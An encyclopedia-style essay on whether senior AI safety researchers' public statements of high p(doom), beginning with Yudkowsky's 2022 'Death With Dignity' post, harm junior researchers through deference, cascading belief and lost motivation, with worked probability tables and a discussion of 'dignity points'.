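# Whether senior researchers' public pessimism harms junior AI safety researchers

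## What senior researchers have said, and what the dispute is about

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm. Much of the technical work concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. Nobody has solved this problem for systems much more capable than people, and researchers disagree widely about whether anybody will in time. Since 2022, several of the best-known researchers have said publicly that they expect failure or consider it a serious possibility. Some colleagues believe these statements harm people who have just joined the field or are thinking about joining. Others answer that researchers with a grim view have a duty to tell their colleagues.

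The dispute is about influence, and "senior" and "junior" refer to influence more than to age or job title. A senior researcher is someone whose views get extra weight because of their standing in the field. Paul Christiano is a clear example. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano led alignment at OpenAI, where he invented the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, then headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and now runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board. A junior researcher is a student, fellow, early-career worker or person hoping to enter the field who has not yet formed a settled view of the risk.

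The number most often at issue is p(doom), the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and users of LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI risk, and reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Public pessimism means stating a high p(doom), or saying that known efforts to prevent catastrophe will fail, where newcomers will read or hear it.

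A p(doom) figure on its own leaves unclear which outcomes count, over what period, and on what assumptions. In spring 2023 Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, a figure charted in *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*. He also thought it about 50% likely that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and the 50% made the headlines. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, has given more than 50% as his own impression and 10 to 20% once he takes other people's opinions into account. People outside the field may also interpret these figures differently from researchers. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, while almost nobody would accept such odds from an aircraft or a drug.

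### The post of 1 April 2022

The dispute became public with "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", a post that Eliezer Yudkowsky published on LessWrong on April Fools' Day. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for longer than almost anyone else.

In the post, Yudkowsky claimed that people were not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that since survival was out of reach, they should aim to help humanity die with a little more dignity. He dismissed each of the field's leading research programmes. He said that MIRI had failed and at least knew it, that Christiano's schemes were too complicated to work in practice before somebody at DeepMind destroyed the world, and that Chris Olah's research on what happens inside neural networks might, at best, allow a speculative warning, which management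 would find reasons to ignore. The rest of the post consisted of questions and answers, in which he defined "dignity points" by the log odds of survival (the logarithm of the ratio of success to failure), warned readers against desperate schemes and argued against lying to keep up morale.

In the last of those questions, an imaginary reader asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky replies that of course it is, then adds that it may be a preview of things he will need to say later. When the reader asks which of the two mental worlds to live in, he tells them to work out what is true and let nothing else decide it. He thus allowed readers to take the post as a joke if they wanted to, though anyone who read closely could see that he meant most of it.

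This did not communicate well. The post drew more than 540 comments. One commenter said it took them a long time to decide whether these were Yudkowsky's real thoughts or his guess at what he would think in some fairly likely future. Another wrote that adopting such a goal amounted emotionally to giving up, whatever the odds. A third, dismayed by the post's score, asked the people who had upvoted it to explain why. Several did, and some of them agreed with the post. One put the chance of success at around 30%, far above anything in the post, but had upvoted it because they thought people should share their beliefs openly.

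The title also caused trouble because it attributed a strategy to an organisation. In a later forum thread, a MIRI staff member explained which parts of the post were true, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, read beforehand and endorsed. The staff member wrote that only the title and the answer about April Fool's Day were jokes, that phrases such as "0%" were loose talk of the kind Yudkowsky often used, and that the rest was his honest view. The staff member also confirmed that a plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by say in decisions, thought success very unlikely, but did not see this as a big change, because Soares had reportedly given a 5% chance of building in sufficient safeguards in 2014.

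MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, nor had it committed itself to staying pessimistic if the situation improved. It did not require its researchers to think in terms of dying with dignity or to hold any particular p(doom), and not everyone on the research team put the chance of success below 5%. In a survey about a year earlier, five MIRI researchers had put the chance of a very bad outcome at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98%. The staff member acknowledged that five answers are too few to describe a research team, but they do show that its members' views differed.

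The person who had raised the question was grateful but still not quite satisfied. They objected that Yudkowsky had been giving extreme odds without explaining what had changed his mind. He had also dismissed most other people's approaches without telling them what to do instead, they said, and some of them felt abandoned. The staff member replied by quoting a discussion that MIRI had published the previous November. In it, Yudkowsky was asked how he would redeploy the field's researchers if he could dictate it, and he began his answer with "I don't know".

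### Grim views beyond MIRI

In 2022 a newcomer could attribute all this to the outlook of one institute. Even then the field as a whole was worried, though mostly far less so. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) lists estimates of the risk from people who take it seriously, ranging from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to above 90% for Yudkowsky. Christiano's estimate was 10 to 20%, and the average among people working in alignment was about 30%. Machine learning researchers were less worried, with a median answer of 5% and a mean of 14.4% in a large survey that same year.

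By late 2026 people with very different jobs were making statements that would once have marked them as MIRI sympathisers. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to the resignation of his colleague Jacob Coxon with a post that put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Millions of people learned that week that researchers routinely share such estimates. Axios pointed out that prominent people had been giving similar figures for years, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in 2025 saw a 25% chance of things going very badly. In its view, this record didn't fit very well with either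 of two public reactions to Hubinger's post, that it was a public relations blunder or that it was marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing.

Christiano went further in November, when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and a meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months. At the same event, Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the first lecture at more length. By a takeover, Christiano meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and that people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. He thought the odds over three years were "something like a coin flip" if development went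 on as fast as possible. He said an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room.

A week later Christiano, whose hopes Yudkowsky had dismissed in 2022, put the risk of AI takeover in the coming year closer to 10% than to 1%, and higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board. These numbers are hard to compare with his earlier ones, because the coin flip assumes development at full speed and the 22% he gave in 2023 had no time limit. Still, his estimate for a single year is now nearly half of his earlier estimate for the whole future.

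The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", revised its dates in the same week as the lectures. The group forecasts when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best human team in the world without any AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected this soonest, had given even odds that it would happen before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters judge that it will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

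Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI was helping. From this they calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues are also pessimistic about the outcome, which does not follow from a 2027 date alone. They think companies are not on track to align such a system, and they want the industry to pause.

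Two weeks later, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop altogether. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, most unnamed, so the report is good evidence that employees commonly discuss such fears, though poor evidence of what share hold them.

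Senior figures still disagree about the risk. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put it below 0.01%, and the philosopher William MacAskill calls the risk of takeover high but not extremely high. In 2022, newcomers heard the grim view mainly from one man with a distinctive style, and critics could reasonably ask him to change his tone. A student in late 2026 may hear it from a prospective employer's head of alignment, an OpenAI board member or the evening news.

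### Credence, framing and advice

Critics and defenders of public pessimism often argue about different things because a speaker like Yudkowsky conveys a credence, a framing, and advice at once. In the 2022 post he wrote that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem", a credence that is true or false regardless of how anyone feels about it. The framing is the emotional stance and wording in which someone presents a credence, as in "Don't invest all your emotion in a reward you probably won't get." The advice is about what to do, as in "You should try to make things better in the real world". That last sentence goes on to remind readers that their efforts will not be enough and that death is coming anyway, so it combines the advice with the credence, and readers understandably did not separate them.

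A pessimistic estimate doesn't determine how a researcher frames the risk or what they advise. The MIRI staff member who wrote the clarification remarked that neither believing p(doom) to be high nor adopting a mental framing device is a strategy. One commenter on the original post proposed replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout, which would have changed the framing without changing any probability. Christiano's odds in November 2026 were dire, but he presented takeover as something to work incredibly hard to avoid. He advised AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which he thought might take six to twelve months.

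One defence of Yudkowsky in the 2022 comments missed this distinction. The most prominent objection was to the post's attitude, and somebody replied that Yudkowsky had discussed the problem with dozens of people, whereas the objector might not have. A co-worker of Yudkowsky's asked which disagreement this was meant to settle, since long experience with AI risk bears on the probability of doom but has little to do with which attitude keeps a given person working. The co-worker thought highly of Yudkowsky's judgement about AI but still would not have recommended the "dignity" framing to everyone.

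### The alleged harm and the reply

Critics argue that when a senior researcher announces that catastrophe is nearly certain, junior researchers come to believe it, often by deference (trusting the person without checking the reasons). In their account, this belief saps motivation, since work that cannot succeed hardly seems worth doing. Some junior researchers then leave the field or never enter it, while others abandon patient research for desperate long shots because they think nothing sensible will work anyway. Each step is an empirical claim that might be false. A newcomer may dismiss the senior researcher's estimate, or believe it and work harder. One reader of the 2022 post, for example, wrote that seeing how little the experts knew had finally persuaded them to try to solve alignment.

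Defenders of public pessimism can accept that all of this happens. Yudkowsky raised the objection himself in 2022, asking whether it was unwise to speak plainly when "fools may be driven to desperation". He answered that he had tried for a while to avoid panicking people, that this had not particularly worked, and that humanity would come closer to surviving if people could discuss the matter openly. His colleague at MIRI argued that high and low values of p(doom) are both factual claims about the world, so demanding more justification from pessimists than from optimists will push people to censor only their pessimistic views.

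How much this reply establishes depends on what a senior researcher owes. Honesty means not saying what one disbelieves and not trying to create a false impression, so it rules out cheering up students with invented odds. Candor also requires volunteering one's real view. A researcher with a p(doom) of 90% who teaches an introductory course and never mentions the figure has not necessarily deceived anyone, and the two sides' real disagreement is over cases like this one.

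## How a senior person's odds become a newcomer's belief

A newcomer who hears a respected researcher put p(doom) at 90% can rarely check the figure, because it sums up years of thought about how AI systems learn, how companies behave under pressure and how hard alignment will be. The newcomer can look into those questions, ignore the estimate, or defer to the researcher, and deferring is often sensible. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), TsviBT, a LessWrong author who once worked on decision theory for MIRI, points out that people care about far more questions than they can master. They mostly get by because other people have thought about the rest.

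The field's training programmes leave fellows little time to form their own views about AI risk, so they defer to others. The post *If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk* draws on its writer's one-to-one career chats with about 75 fellows, mostly in governance, at five AI safety and governance programmes. The writer thinks a large fraction of fellows could not explain even one way AI might cause a catastrophe without appealing to authority. Fellowships last 8 to 12 weeks, mentors want help with their own research agendas, and future employers look for a finished paper. It is also embarrassing to tell colleagues at an elite programme on extinction risk that one doesn't know why there is a risk. These are only impressions, and the writer admits to having the same difficulty.

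It can be hard to notice your own deference. In 2016, when people asked TsviBT why he worked on decision theory, he gave a technical explanation. He now wishes he had said "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that" and added that he knew some mathematics. He believes many people followed Yudkowsky into technical research in this way, and that too few tried to persuade the world not to build dangerous AI.

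Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to the same forum, objected that anyone planning a career in AI safety could have examined the strategy first. Dai had criticised some of Yudkowsky's strategic judgements at the time, and partly blamed him for writing so confidently and not discouraging deference. TsviBT replied that each of these questions could fill a career and that he had been very young. That is a good answer for someone in the first months of a fellowship, but a weaker one for someone five years into the field.

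### Garfinkel's warning about new members

Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) is the fullest argument that newcomers were deferring too much to one pessimist. Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, wrote most of it after "Death With Dignity" and posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum that June. He agreed that it is reasonable to take notice when someone who has studied AI risk for years thinks catastrophe very likely. But he argued that people estimating the risk should give Yudkowsky no more weight than anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he described as still extremely high.

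Garfinkel saw three harms in overestimating the probability of doom. People set priorities badly and neglect other dangers, including other existential risks from AI. The community becomes anxious and alienated. It also comes to seem irrational, cultish or even threatening, which makes it harder to recruit and keep people for important work. He worried most about new members, who may be especially inclined to defer to famous figures and may not know how widely opinions differ. He thought a decent number of people were "more freaked out than they need to be".

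His evidence for this was thin, and he didn't claim otherwise. He offered his own impression and mentioned some worrying anecdotes he had recently come across, without describing them. Also, only some of the harms depend on whether the pessimists are wrong. If p(doom) really is above 90%, a student who drops pandemic prevention for AI safety may have set priorities well, but anxiety hurts just as much whether the forecast is right or wrong.

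Garfinkel argued from Yudkowsky's forecasting record that Yudkowsky was probably overconfident. Until at least 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly and wipe out humanity by default. He guessed this would happen "no later than 2010." In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. His institute was also promoting a new programming language, Flare, which it expected to solve problems that no other language realistically could.

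Garfinkel's other examples are open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement using little computing power to write an AI that would improve itself and soon transform the world. Hanson thought data and computing power would matter more, and Garfinkel thought the next decade of AI progress favoured Hanson on that point. By the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50%, but Garfinkel thought the arguments still had large gaps and relied too heavily on a very sudden jump in AI abilities. Yudkowsky later gave weight to "coherence arguments", which use a theorem about rational choice to predict how advanced AI will behave. Other researchers have since criticised these arguments. Finally, Garfinkel complained that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this record into account.

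### Replies to Garfinkel

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" in a heading, said that a fuller review would surely look better for Yudkowsky, and put the chance that he would eventually want to correct something at about 50%. Critics still objected. One commenter said that anybody could write an equally damning post about any leading figure in effective altruism by going back far enough. The commenter, for example, had believed in high school that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. The commenter also thought several of the disputed predictions were correct. Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and the 2001 forecast included the caveat that it was "only a guess".

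Another commenter replied that disowning a bad prediction does not remove it from one's record. The first commenter partly agreed but said that a forecaster who has visibly learned from a mistake is less likely to repeat it. As evidence, he quoted a dialogue in which Yudkowsky makes fun of "a certain teenaged futurist" who predicted nanotechnological war before 2015. Yudkowsky was acknowledging his own mistake, but a newcomer could easily miss that he was the teenager.

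Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected under Garfinkel's post that inventing the arguments for AI risk was much harder than forecasting next year's events, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that cautious people have cleaner records largely because they have made few big claims. He thought deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and for that he would trust Yudkowsky's general direction more than almost anyone's. Garfinkel replied that a person can be unusually innovative without giving unusually reliable probabilities. He said the community already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%.

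Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, showed why the estimated chance of doom from AI might matter. Work to stop a pandemic from ending humanity helps only if AI doesn't end it first. Someone who accepts a 99.99% chance of doom from AI must therefore value that work at a ten-thousandth of what it would be worth without the AI risk, while someone who puts the chance below 50% would value it at more than half. A student choosing between pandemic prevention and AI safety could reach opposite decisions depending on whose estimate they believed.

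Ngo answered that nobody should adopt one number from a worldview without considering the rest of it. He inferred that Yudkowsky also thinks money spent on AI safety achieves very little, which is a reason against spending more. He then took the example of an organisation to support Yudkowsky's own research. Its value would depend on whether Yudkowsky was right about a few key claims. If Yudkowsky's credence in them is 90% and everyone else's is 10%, someone who defers entirely to Yudkowsky will value the organisation nine times as highly as someone who defers entirely to everyone else. A more careful person might halve Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence and give the result 30% of the weight. That yields 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or about 20%, which is only twice everyone else's figure.

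Neither of them wanted anyone to copy Yudkowsky's literal probabilities, since both considered him systematically overconfident. Ngo's kind of deference takes considerable study, because a reader has to understand a worldview well to draw on it while allowing for overconfidence. A newcomer who adopts the claim that humanity is doomed without learning the reasons for it has adopted the part Ngo thought least worth deferring to.

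Several critics wanted less talk of deference. Ngo pointed readers to a new post by Christiano that listed which of Yudkowsky's arguments he accepted and which he didn't. Garfinkel thought that post was more useful than his own, but he saw no need to choose between arguments and trust, because non-experts always rely on both. Yudkowsky has never asked for deference. In another grim post, from June 2022, he wrote that the field needed people who could have written the post's list of dangers from scratch, unprompted.

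After the discussion, Garfinkel said he would write a second version of the post differently. He had not really shown how to weigh Yudkowsky's mistakes against his long experience and early insight, so he would either defend his advice on deference properly or present the post only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He would explain that he had formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record from reading old papers and mailing lists, and had then used the first examples that came to mind. He would also make a more limited claim about sudden jumps in AI ability, and qualify or drop the example about coherence arguments.

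He still believed that mistaken pessimism does real damage and that deference to Yudkowsky is common. As evidence of deference, he cited the reaction to "Death With Dignity", which contained no significant new arguments and which he believed would have had far less impact under another author's name. The reaction is fair evidence that Yudkowsky's opinions carry weight, but many of the people who reacted were objecting, so it is poor evidence that readers adopted those opinions.

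### One opinion counted five times

Garfinkel suspected that some of this influence travelled through deference cascades, in which people defer to others who are themselves deferring. Even a careful newcomer could then mistake one person's opinion for the independent view of many.

Suppose a newcomer starts with a credence of 10% in catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then hears a senior researcher say that doom is likely. To update, the newcomer multiplies the odds by the probability that the researcher would say this if catastrophe were coming, divided by the probability that they would say it if it were not. If the researcher is three times as likely to say it when catastrophe is coming, the odds triple to 3 to 9, and the credence rises to 25%. Each further pessimist who reached the same view independently triples the odds again.

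| Independent pessimists | Odds of catastrophe | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| 4 | 81 to 9 | 90% |
| 5 | 243 to 9 | about 96% |

Now suppose that the other four were only repeating the first. They would have done so whether or not catastrophe was coming, so hearing them should multiply the odds by 1, which leaves the probability at 25%. The newcomer who reached 96% made only one mistake, which was to assume that all five had investigated the question separately.

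Real cases usually fall somewhere in between, because people who defer often look into part of the argument themselves. If each of the four later voices deserved a factor of 1.3 instead of 3, the newcomer should end up at about 49%. The factor of 3 is only an illustration, and it may be too high for voices within the field, because people who consider the risk negligible seldom take jobs in AI safety. A student at an AI safety event would therefore meet plenty of worried people even if the danger were small.

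Commenters on Garfinkel's post disagreed about this point. One said that Nate Soares had entered the field much later than Yudkowsky and was no less able, yet had arrived at roughly the same p(doom), which looked like an independent second opinion. Another doubted that it was very independent, since MIRI was unlikely to choose a director who disagreed.

People do seem prone to the error. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports four experiments in which participants read several texts that made claims about a question. Agreement among the texts made participants more confident, as it should, but they were just as confident when all the agreement went back to one primary source as when the sources were independent. Other psychologists have since found mixed results on how well people spot such dependence. The texts were student essays and news articles, so the experiments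 show a general weakness but don't measure how strongly it affects someone training for research.

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke guessed that people in the field were treating each other's timelines (forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive) as independent when they all came from perhaps ten people. Groups of friends would then converge on a date for no good reason and think the question was more or less settled. Clarke thought discussions of p(doom) had a similar problem.

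A survey that Clarke announced in the post drew 91 answers from forum users about whom they deferred to on timelines. They most often named themselves or Ajeya Cotra, who had written an influential forecast based on the computing power of the brain. Yudkowsky came in the next group, with Kokotajlo, Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, a prominent funder of AI safety work. On timelines, at least, the field doesn't seem to defer to Yudkowsky alone. But the respondents were self-selected, and one of the organisers suspected that some claimed independent views because it is cool to have them. One reader of the results admitted that their own view relied heavily on Cotra's and Kokotajlo's forecasts, though they would give both less weight if they were seeing them for the first time.

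Technical detail can make a cascade hard to notice. A commenter on Clarke's post described a listener who is told that AI is a certain number of years away for various technical reasons. The listener thinks the reasons were persuasive, when really they were an excuse to trust the speaker. The speaker also may not know the counterarguments or may not mention them. TsviBT warned in *Dangers of deference* (2022) that the distortions from deference grow when people choose whom to trust by how many others already trust them. A newcomer with no other way of telling who is competent will often choose this way.

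A fairly simple experiment would measure this step directly. Another of Clarke's commenters suggested asking people for their credence in a claim, showing them someone else's estimate, and then asking again. Some participants would see an expert's estimate and others a layperson's. Asking new fellows for their p(doom) in this way would show how much a senior researcher's estimate changes theirs.

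### Alarm that groups reflect back

A cascade misleads people about how much evidence they have. A group might also make its members more frightened without giving them any evidence, real or apparent. Valentine, who used to help run reasoning workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality, describes such a process in *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025).

In Valentine's account, some people who talk about AI doom carry an old distress, perhaps from infancy, that they cannot put into words. They express it by describing the world as horrifying. When others in the group agree, it feels a little like being heard but brings no comfort, so they describe the world as even worse. Valentine compares the result to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to keep rising in pitch. The process is hard to interrupt because AI really is dangerous, so anyone who suggests that the group's mood has other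 causes seems to be dismissing the danger.

Valentine's evidence for this is mostly personal. He remembers rationalist parties in the 2010s where conversation drifted to infinite torture, and he now hears people say there is no point in saving for retirement. His parents had lived through so many predicted ends of the world that they shrugged off each new one. He says he isn't sure anything like this is happening, and that if it isn't, that might be hard to prove.

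He therefore proposed that the community pause and seriously reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 feels basically as it did in mid-2025. He likened this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell an investment if it falls to a price set in advance. He didn't ask anyone to change course before then, and he admitted that he couldn't define "basically like it does today" precisely.

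Commenters thought the date was wrong. One said that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so about 80% of recorded predictions would still stand after an uneventful 2028. Another pointed out that a delay is little evidence of how dangerous superintelligence will be when it comes. A third agreed that burnout was a real problem, but thought people should relax now and sprint as the end gets near, rather than sprint now and relax in 2028.

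Valentine replied to the first objection that he hadn't known this. Almost everything he heard was about AGI (AI with general abilities like a person's) in the next few years. He had been in the community since 2011 and still misjudged what its members expected. The commenters thought that alarming forecasts with short dates get more attention than moderate ones, which is a simpler explanation than childhood distress. Valentine added that most people can't hold a 10% risk of disaster in their heads and will assume the disaster either won't happen or certainly will. If he is right, a newcomer can turn a senior colleague's careful 10% into a belief in doom even without a cascade.

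Kokotajlo, who had led the "AI 2027" scenario, provided the best evidence against a constantly rising alarm, or Shepard tone, because his forecasts moved in both directions for stated reasons. Valentine wondered whether the scenario's writers had believed in such an early date or had chosen it to frighten people. Kokotajlo answered that he had believed it, and that over the past year his forecast had moved about a year later, to even odds by the end of 2028. He called the change "really nice, psychologically". His forecast moved earlier again in November 2026, largely because of METR's estimate.

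Valentine could answer that he was describing a mood, which might keep worsening however the forecasts changed. He asked several times what anyone could observe by 2028 that would distinguish a worsening situation from a worsening mood. Commenters mostly answered with signs that AI was progressing more slowly, and he told one of them that this missed his point. Without such a test, his account remains a guess. His condition for 2028 also looks unlikely to hold, since AI that helps build its successors is already a large change from mid-2025.

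### True beliefs and borrowed optimism

A newcomer who believes in doom because five friends do has a weak reason for the belief, but it may still be true. Another of Clarke's commenters recalled hearing from more than a dozen people in 2018 that AI was about to reach a certain milestone. Hardly any of them could say why. They had heard it from smart people they trusted, who had heard it from other smart people, and the claim traced back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Their agreement was no more evidence than Hassabis's word alone, but he was in a very good position to know, and AI passed the milestone about a year later.

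Optimism can spread this way too. If the newcomer who started at 10% hears five independent optimists, each of whom cuts the odds to a third, the credence falls to about 0.05%. If four of them were repeating the first, it should fall only to just below 4%. A student whose professors all dismiss AI risk because Yann LeCun does is as badly informed as one whose friends all quote Yudkowsky. Some people also treat an outsider's opinion as evidence for the opposite. A commenter on Clarke's post worried that when Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of deep learning, says current methods can't lead to human-level AI, people in AI safety might become more convinced that it is near.

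Garfinkel suggested in a footnote that newcomers who must defer would do better to give a lot of weight to the average view of smart people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on AI risk. In 2022 that would have greatly lowered the risk estimates of most of Yudkowsky's followers, because most people working in alignment put the risk far lower than he did. Christiano and others have since become much gloomier, so a newcomer who follows Garfinkel's advice today may end up badly frightened without ever having read Yudkowsky.

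## How a grim forecast affects the will to work

Newcomers who come to believe that catastrophe is nearly certain, whether by deferring to others or by studying the arguments, have to decide whether trying to prevent it is worth a career. Critics of public pessimism expect many to conclude that there is little point, and the arithmetic partly supports that conclusion.

### What a doubling of the odds buys

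Suppose a research project would double humanity's odds of survival (the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving). If the chance is 50%, the odds are 1 to 1, and doubling them to 2 to 1 raises the chance to 66.7%. If the chance is only 1%, the odds are 1 to 99, and doubling them to 2 to 99 raises the chance to about 1.98%. In general, the project raises a chance of p to 2p/(1 + p). The last column of the table gives the base-2 logarithm of the odds, the scale on which Yudkowsky based his remedy.

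| Chance of survival | Chance after doubling the odds | Gain in percentage points | Log odds before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | 3.17 → 4.17 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 0 → 1 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 | −3.17 → −2.17 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 | −6.63 → −5.63 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | −9.96 → −8.96 |

When the chance of survival starts at 0.1%, the project raises it by about 1/167 as much as when it starts at 50%. The gain is largest when the starting chance is about 41% and shrinks on both sides, so a very confident optimist has little reason to join the field either. Someone who thinks survival is 99.9% likely would expect the same project to add only 0.05 percentage points.

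Yudkowsky had this S-shaped curve in mind in his 2022 post. He placed humanity far down its flat lower end, where doubling the chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%", and he admitted that this could make it hard to keep fighting. His own effort had followed the curve. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival looked about 50% likely and had burned himself out to some degree. By the time of the post, he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard.

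### Whether the stakes restore the case for working

A small change in probability can matter a great deal when eight billion lives depend on it. Suppose that one person's career raises humanity's odds of survival by one part in ten thousand. If the chance of survival is 50%, that career saves about 200,000 lives in expectation (the number of lives multiplied by the change in probability). If the chance is 0.1%, as a pessimist might believe, it saves about 800. That is 250 times fewer, but very few jobs save 800 people. The one part in ten thousand is only an illustration, and a real career might achieve nothing or do harm.

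Rob Bensinger, the MIRI staff member who had clarified which parts of the post were serious, made a similar argument in reply to a commenter. The commenter had said that if the work was futile, it would be more dignified to get whatever else one could out of the remaining time. Bensinger replied that the long-term future was worth so much more than anyone's next few years that giving up early would be an arithmetic error.

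Other commenters weren't convinced that large stakes settle the matter. One calculated that spending $10 billion to cut the chance of 10 billion deaths by one in ten thousand would save a million lives in expectation, at $10,000 each. The commenter thought the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides bed nets, was better value. The answer changes for people who also count the future generations that extinction would prevent. The same commenter distrusted arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous payoff, and would start to discount them at probabilities of around one in a thousand. The commenter would drop the objection if the chance of success was above 1%.

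A reader therefore needed to know roughly how small the chance of survival was, and couldn't tell from "0%". One commenter complained that it could mean anything from 0.1 to 0.00000001. Bensinger said he would be shocked if Yudkowsky's figure were as low as one in a billion. One in 100,000 was much lower than his own estimate, but it wouldn't have made him suspect a misunderstanding. In the example above, a career is worth about eight lives if the chance is one in 100,000, and less than a thousandth of a life if it is one in a billion. Readers who took "0%" literally could reasonably conclude that the work was pointless, while those who read it as a loose way of saying 0.1% could just as reasonably conclude that the work was better than almost any other job.

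Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who put the chance of success at about 30%, wrote that she might have given up alignment research at the odds Yudkowsky apparently believed in. She would not accept a year of torture for an astronomically small increase in the chance of a good future, and she doubted that human values work the way such calculations assume. Bensinger answered that he would accept a year of torture to create ten planets' worth of thriving civilisations, or would at least take a pill that gave him the resolve to do it. Kosoy thought he probably wouldn't take the pill.

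Even people who accept the calculation may not feel like working. If the chance of survival is 0.1%, a researcher expects to work for years and then die in the catastrophe in 999 cases out of 1,000. All the value of the work lies in the remaining case, which is hard to keep in mind from day to day. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short explanation of Yudkowsky's post, says that people who care about survival but see no action with a decent chance of achieving it often do nothing, when they should do whatever has the best chance. They might lie in bed with paralysing depression, or spend a salary from a big technology company on short-term pleasures. The explanation adds that changing one's psychology would be ideal, but that people have rarely managed it.

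### Dignity points

Yudkowsky's remedy was to have people count dignity points, which measure the log odds of humanity's survival. Each doubling of the odds adds one point, whether it raises the chance of survival from 50% to 66.7% or from 0.1% to 0.2%, so a researcher with a grim forecast can achieve as much on this scale as one with a hopeful forecast. Ten doublings would raise the chance from 0.1% to just over 50%. Yudkowsky agreed that humanity would survive with enough points, but he told readers not to get their hopes up.

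One commenter showed that log odds would make a bad final goal by comparing a certain 0.5% chance of survival with an even gamble between a 0.1% chance and a 1% chance. The gamble gives a 0.55% chance overall, so anyone who wants humanity to survive should take it. But its average log odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.32%, so someone maximizing dignity points would turn it down.

Yudkowsky replied that dignity points are a guide for the short term. He compared them to betting only a fraction of one's money at a time. A gambler who expects many more good bets should refuse one with a 51% chance of doubling the money and a 49% chance of losing it all. In the long run, he said, people should still aim for the probability of survival itself, and pursue dignity points only "until you're out of the curve's basement". This defence depends on having many more chances to improve the odds,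 so it is weaker for someone who expects, as the AI Futures Project did in November 2026, that AI will probably be able to replace the best human researchers within about a year.

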